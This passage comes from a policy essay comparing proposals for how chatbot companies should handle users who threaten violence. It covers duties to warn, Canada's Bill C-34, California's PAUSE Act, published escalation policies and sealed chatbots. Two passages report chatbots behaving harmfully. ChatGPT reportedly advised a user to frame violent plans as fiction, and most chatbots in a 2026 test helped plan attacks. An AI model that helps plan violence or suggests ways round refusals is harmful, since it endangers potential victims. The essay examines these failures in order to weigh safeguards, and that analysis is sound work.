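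A triage agency could partly address both objections. Canadian banks send their reports to a financial intelligence agency, which decides what to pass on to the police. A similar agency for chatbots could employ trained threat assessors. Diab accepts that this might reduce over-reporting, but points out that companies would still have to scan millions of private conversations and that the agency would still receive fragments. He is right about the scanning, but the agency could supply some of the missing context if the law let it check police and firearms records. It would then hold files on many people who had done nothing wrong.

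Sean Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, fears that a reporting duty would turn companies into agents of the government and make their searches unconstitutional. American appeals courts have accepted a duty to report child abuse images where the law doesn't order companies to look for them, so this danger is greater for a duty to scan than for a duty to report. Zadig still describes an ethical obligation to act on threats, and says that companies have to research where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they have the means to follow through. A company that had to report mere suspicion would have less reason to do that research, and the police would get more reports with less information in each.

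Diab prefers voluntary standards that companies develop with police and health professionals. In early March 2026, Sam Altman assured Canada's AI minister that OpenAI would look again at past cases under its new criteria, a commitment that O'Leary's February letter did not include. Governments can make and revise such agreements quickly, but they can't enforce them. The public can't tell whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise unless the company publishes how many old cases it reopened and how many of the users involved it reported.

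### A duty to warn, from therapists to chatbots

A narrower proposal draws on the law governing therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at the University of California, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. His doctors decided he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police. Officers detained him briefly but let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her.

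Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Under California's current statute, a therapist meets this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that allow therapists to disclose a threat without requiring it, and four that have no such rule.

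Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, proposes a duty to warn for AI companies in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026). The duty would arise only after software had flagged a user and people had reviewed the conversation, and it could begin with the most serious and credible threats. As in *Tarasoff*, the moral argument is that someone who has special knowledge of a danger and can easily warn others should do so. Lior thinks the duty is even easier to justify for a company than for a therapist, because a company owes its users much less confidentiality.

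The law protects chatbot conversations less than therapy, but that is a weak reason to think that reporting them would do less harm. Many people confide in chatbots as if the conversations were private, so a report could harm them just as much as it would harm a therapy patient. The weaker protection may only mean that the law hasn't yet adapted to how people use chatbots.

Lior's duty would work best in a case like Darren Zhou's, where the user describes a plan to kill a particular woman. If the duty followed California's rule for therapists, the company would have to try to warn both her and the police. Warning her matters because the police may not stop the attacker; they knew about Poddar and released him. A woman who knows about a threat can stay with a friend or change her route to work, even if the police do nothing.

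Jesse Van Rootselaar's case is harder, although Lior calls it relatively straightforward because OpenAI's software had flagged the account and its staff had read the messages. No public account of the 2025 conversations identifies an intended victim. Some courts have applied *Tarasoff* wherever the harm was foreseeable, while others have required a closer link to a particular victim. Under the stricter approach, the duty might depend on whether a user who wrote about shooting people named the local secondary school or only mentioned "a school".

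Lior recognises that moderators are not clinicians and that even clinicians predict violence badly. A negligence rule partly allows for this, because a company that took reasonable care would not be liable just for a wrong prediction. But a jury would judge the company's decision after someone had died, when the warning signs look much clearer than they did to the reviewer. Edwards's estimate that mandatory duties for therapists increased homicides is uncertain, but it is another reason to keep any duty for chatbots narrow.

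### The incentive not to look

If a company's duty begins when its staff review a flagged conversation, the company can avoid the duty by reviewing fewer conversations. It could raise the score at which its software flags a message, or cut the number of reviewers and let the queue grow. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness now that the danger is well known.

But once a court holds companies responsible for what they should have noticed, the narrow duty starts to become a duty to monitor everybody, which Lior wants to avoid. A legislature could write a more stable rule. For example, it could require companies to review, within a fixed time, every conversation that their own software scores above a published level, and protect companies that do so in good faith. Companies would still choose the level, but outsiders could see if one raised it.

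Courts may settle some of these questions before legislators do. In March 2026, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who killed himself the previous October, sued Google over his son's relationship with its Gemini chatbot. The complaint alleges that Google flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content but never restricted it, even after Gavalas uploaded photographs of knives and a video of himself crying.

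The suit includes claims of "failure to warn", which in product law usually means that a company didn't tell users about its product's dangers. A *Tarasoff* claim would instead be that Google knew Gavalas was in danger and should have acted. Lior thinks the 38 flags could support such a claim. It would help to know whether anyone at Google read the flagged conversations, because the narrow duty Lior proposes would have arisen only if someone did.

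The Tumbler Ridge suits raise the question more directly, because OpenAI admits that its staff read the messages. If the judge rejects the company's argument that it had no duty to warn the police, juries could decide whether a company's threshold for reporting users was reasonable. Companies might then report many more users, because a bereaved family would have a much stronger case than a harmless user reported in good faith would.

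### A published escalation policy

New York University's Center on Tech Policy has proposed regulating how companies decide instead of punishing them for individual mistakes. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 998 and 911* summarises the framework. Chatbot companies covered by it would have to write, publish and follow a policy for handling signs of violence. Human reviewers would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the government. Companies could choose how to respond to content that is worrying but not clearly illegal, for example by directing a user in crisis to 988, the American crisis line. They would have no general duty to monitor users.

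This framework would hold a company accountable for carrying out its policy in good faith, so the company would have less reason to report everyone its software flagged. Publishing the policy would also reduce the vagueness that Cheon and colleagues found in companies' current policies. A user could find out beforehand whether buying a gun or naming a date would affect the company's decision to report them.

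However, the test for referral is similar to the one OpenAI applied to Van Rootselaar in June 2025. Her account would probably have fallen into the category where the company may choose its response, so closing it without telling anyone could have complied with the framework. The warehouse worker, who has a target and a weapon but no date, might fall into that category too.

A defender of the framework could answer that the published policy would have to explain what happens to such users. The company might promise to alert a minor's parents, or to do a second review if a banned user comes back. But a company could publish a vague policy and follow it. The framework would therefore need minimum requirements for what a policy contains, and someone with the power to check the company's records against its policy.

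### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34) on June 10, 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge attack. It would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and chatbots. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), a company that broke the rules could face a penalty of 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is greater, and higher fines for the most serious offences.

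Under section 51 of the bill's text, as published by the Parliament of Canada, a chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. It must also direct the user to a crisis service that suits the situation, is available at that moment and lets the user talk to a human being. The bill does not require chatbot companies to tell the police about a dangerous user.

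DLA Piper considers this almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge, but whether it would have changed much there is unclear. OpenAI says ChatGPT had already recommended professional help to Van Rootselaar many times. A person who answers immediately may be more persuasive than a chatbot's advice to seek help. The user still has to make contact, though, and a counsellor trained mainly for suicidal callers may not know how to respond to someone who wants to kill a classmate.

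Under section 58, each company must give the Commission a safety plan that includes its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. It must also give the number of notifications it made, the agencies it notified and the circumstances. The section does not require companies to notify the police, and a company with no criteria could comply by stating that it has none.

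These plans would fill some of the gaps in OpenAI's figures, but not the most important ones. Section 58 does not require companies to disclose what the police found, or how many users they banned for violence without reporting them. The public version of the plan must leave out the circumstances of every notification, and companies must also withhold them from researchers who get access to data through the Commission. Outsiders would therefore see how many people a company reported, but could not judge whether it was right to report them. Withholding the circumstances protects criminal investigations, but the rule has no exception for cases that ended long ago.

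Section 52 also requires companies to adopt any measures that future regulations set for users who express an intention to kill. A government might try to use those regulations to require police reports without passing another law. Section 66 lets employees ask the Commission to keep their identity confidential when they make submissions about their company. OpenAI staff who wanted to report Van Rootselaar could have gone to such a regulator, but they would have had trouble identifying a duty the company had broken.

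Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, makes the main civil liberties case against the bill's chatbot rules. In an Epoch Times article, he argues that a company can't find every conversation covered by section 51 without examining a vast number of lawful ones. He also expects the penalties and unclear wording to push companies into sending false positives to the police.

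The first part of this objection is stronger against human monitoring than against interruption. A chatbot has to process every message to answer it, so it could interrupt a conversation without storing a flag or showing the text to an employee. The second part is less convincing, because a company could face a penalty for failing to interrupt a chat but not for failing to call the police. The bill therefore gives companies more reason to interrupt too often than to call the police too often. Still, a company may not want to publish a plan showing that it never contacts the police, especially after an attack.

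The government also tabled a statement on October 19 about how the bill may affect rights under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The statement, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the main rights involved. It explains that a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. An amendment requiring companies to scan conversations and report users to the police would be much harder to defend under that standard than an automatic interruption.

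British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has suggested that OpenAI may have had a chance to prevent the shooting. The bill as introduced would still not require a company in OpenAI's position in June 2025 to call the police. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, calls the bill an important first step whose effect depends on the details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

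On December 5, 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Much of the debate has concerned other parts of the bill, especially its ban on social media accounts for children under 16. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) criticises the decision to leave dozens of important issues to later regulations. DLA Piper expects that all the provisions could take years to come into force.

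### California's PAUSE Act and the prosecutors' letter

California's PAUSE Act would involve a human reviewer only after the user had received a warning. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), the bill covers "credible crisis expressions", statements that in context reasonably indicate an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. The chatbot would have to respond to the first one with a supportive message, contact details for the 988 crisis line and notice of what will happen after a second. If it detected another within 72 hours, it would have to stop replying until an employee or agent of the company had read the statements in context, chosen a response and recorded the reasons. Depending on the company's published policy, the reviewer could resume the chat, close the account or notify "appropriate contacts or authorities".

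Suppose the warehouse worker writes on Monday night that he will shoot his supervisor, and he gets a warning. If he writes it again on Wednesday, the chat stops and a person reads it. If he doesn't write it again until Friday night, the 72 hours have passed and he gets only another warning, unless the company does more than the bill requires.

The warning is the bill's most attractive feature for privacy, because users would know beforehand that a stranger may read their messages. Someone who was only venting could then stop. But a careful attacker could also stop, or rephrase his plan as fiction, because he would know exactly when to be careful. The bill's supporters could reply that the bill is meant mainly to interrupt a crisis, and that many people in crisis don't plan how to avoid detection.

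A constitutional problem may be harder to solve. The bill requires companies to monitor conversations for these statements, and American courts can treat a search required by law as a government search. Directing people to a crisis line is easier to defend than sending their words to the police, so the legal risk would grow if the bill's reviews regularly led to police referrals.

An industry group, the California Broadband & Video Association, makes a narrower objection, that the definition of "companion chatbot" is too broad. According to the committee's analysis, general-purpose products such as ChatGPT can qualify, so the rules could apply to far more people than the users of apps that offer an artificial friend. If a company broke the rules, users could sue it for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater.

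CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026) shows that the bill reached the state Senate on May 21, 2026, and went to the Rules Committee. The record ends there, so it does not show whether the bill became law.

Some American officials are asking companies to act without waiting for legislation. On December 3, 2026, a group of 21 prosecutors, including all five New York City district attorneys, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies about gun violence. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), they asked the companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. They also want chatbots to enter a "crisis protocol" when a user interested in guns shows violent or suicidal intent, and to stay in it even if the user then claims to be role-playing.

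The last request would close the loophole of presenting violence as fiction, which ChatGPT reportedly advised Van Rootselaar to use. It would also lock out a novelist whose first message the software had misread, because explaining that the violence was fictional would no longer help. A company could reduce that harm by letting a human reviewer lift the restriction, but the reviewer would have to read the chat.

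### Responses that leave the police out

Besides ending some violent chats and alerting parents, OpenAI could extend its trusted contacts feature, which now covers only self-harm, to threats against others. The contact might know about a recent divorce or a gun in the house, while a reviewer at OpenAI usually wouldn't.

But the contact could be the person in danger. One of the users described earlier killed his mother, and a lonely man might well name his mother as his contact. A reviewer could withhold the alert if the user threatened the contact in the conversation, but the user might not say who his target is. The studies of past attackers also found that people close to them often noticed something worrying but didn't act. An alert from a company might make relatives take a remark more seriously, but it wouldn't teach them how to deal with it.

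Refusing to help intrudes less on users' privacy than any other response, and chatbots could have refused much more often in the spring of 2026. The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* describes a March test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which researchers asked ten chatbots for help planning a violent attack. The chatbots helped in about 80% of 720 responses, and only Claude and Snapchat's My AI typically refused. Companies have released newer models since, so the figure may be out of date. Refusing also doesn't address the user's intentions, and Van Rootselaar kept writing to ChatGPT despite its many refusals.

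Connecting people with human help is harder than displaying a phone number. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on responsible AI, lists several problems that companies face with suicide and self-harm. Risk assessments predict real behaviour poorly, some users don't want a human to get involved, and a chatbot that tries to sound understanding can end up reinforcing delusions. These problems probably apply to violence too. Diab argues that the main failure in Tumbler Ridge may have been in mental health and crisis care, since the police and doctors already knew a great deal. If he is right, funding local threat-assessment teams could do more to prevent violence than any change to a chatbot, and a company's referral would also be more useful where such a team existed.

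### Chatbots their makers cannot read

On May 13, 2026, Meta introduced a WhatsApp mode that prevents the company from reading what users type to its chatbot. The AI processes the conversation inside hardware that Meta designed to block its own access. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis calls this the first mass-market example of privacy that depends on a system's design instead of a company's promise. He had earlier proposed the idea under the name "Sealed Mode".

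If a company can't read a conversation, it can't easily refer it to police, hand it over in response to a legal demand or expose it in a data breach. This protects users from much more than mistaken police reports. In the copyright case against OpenAI, the plaintiffs' demands eventually covered more than 100 million conversations. Keeping conversations unreadable to the company also makes it much harder for a later government to extend a search for murder plans to protesters.

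The drawback of a sealed chatbot is that nobody at the company can step in. If Van Rootselaar had used one in June 2025, no reviewer would have read her messages, and OpenAI could not have examined them after the attack to find out what went wrong. Christakis accepts that the design reopens the long argument over encryption, though here the provider is a party to the conversation.

The AI still has to process the user's words inside the sealed hardware, where it can try to prevent violence by refusing to help, ending the chat or connecting the user to a crisis line. A sealed chatbot might be able to comply with section 51 of Bill C-34. However, the bill excludes private messaging features, and regulations or a court may have to decide whether a chatbot inside a messaging app counts as one.

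People planning attacks might choose sealed chatbots. Careful attackers can already run a model on their own computers, so banning sealed services would mostly stop people who don't take such precautions. But Zhou and Livelsberger typed their plans and questions into ordinary ChatGPT accounts, which suggests that some dangerous people take few precautions. Companies might therefore still see many careless attackers' chats if users had to switch the sealed mode on, but they would see none if it was always on.

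Lior predicts that companies under a duty to warn would make conversations inaccessible to their staff unless software flagged them. This is a possible compromise, because most users would have real privacy and reviewers could still read the most alarming chats. The privacy would last only as long as the software's list of alarming subjects stayed short. Unlike a fully sealed system, this one would have a list that a government could order the company to expand, for example to find people seeking illegal abortions.

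### The proposals side by side

The table describes each proposal as its supporters or drafters present it. The last column is a judgement based on the incentives each proposal creates.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Recipient | Safeguards | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank-style duty | A suspicious conversation | The company files, then officials assess | Police or a triage agency | Few so far, though an agency could filter reports | Many false positives |
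| Narrow duty to warn | A serious, credible threat that software has flagged and people have reviewed | The company first, a court afterwards | Police, and the victim if known | Human review and a reasonable-care standard | Misses vague threats, and may discourage monitoring |
| New York University framework | A credible, specific and imminent threat | A human reviewer under a published policy | Police, or a crisis line in other cases | Privacy protections and no general monitoring | Misses slow-moving cases |
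| Bill C-34 | A user expresses an intention to kill, injure or self-harm | The software | A crisis service with a human | Public safety plans and a regulator | Interrupts harmless users, and leaves police reports to the company |
| PAUSE Act | Two crisis expressions within 72 hours | A human moderator | Whoever the company's policy names | A warning before review, and written reasons | Misses people who wait or disguise their plans |
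| Trusted contacts for threats | Signs of serious danger | Software and a reviewer | Someone the user chose | The user's consent, and no transcript | The contact may be the target or do nothing |
| Unreadable chatbots | None outside the chat | The software | Nobody | The company has nothing it can read | Misses everyone the chatbot can't dissuade |

Several of these proposals could operate together. A country could require chatbots to interrupt violent conversations, make companies publish their referral policies and add a narrow duty to warn an identifiable victim. The exception is chatbots whose conversations the company can't read, because the company would be unable to report them. A government that wants both a duty to report and strong privacy would have to decide whether companies may avoid the duty by offering such chatbots. Allowing this would give companies that dislike the duty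 an easy way to avoid it, while forbidding it would mean every user has to accept a chatbot whose conversations the company can read.
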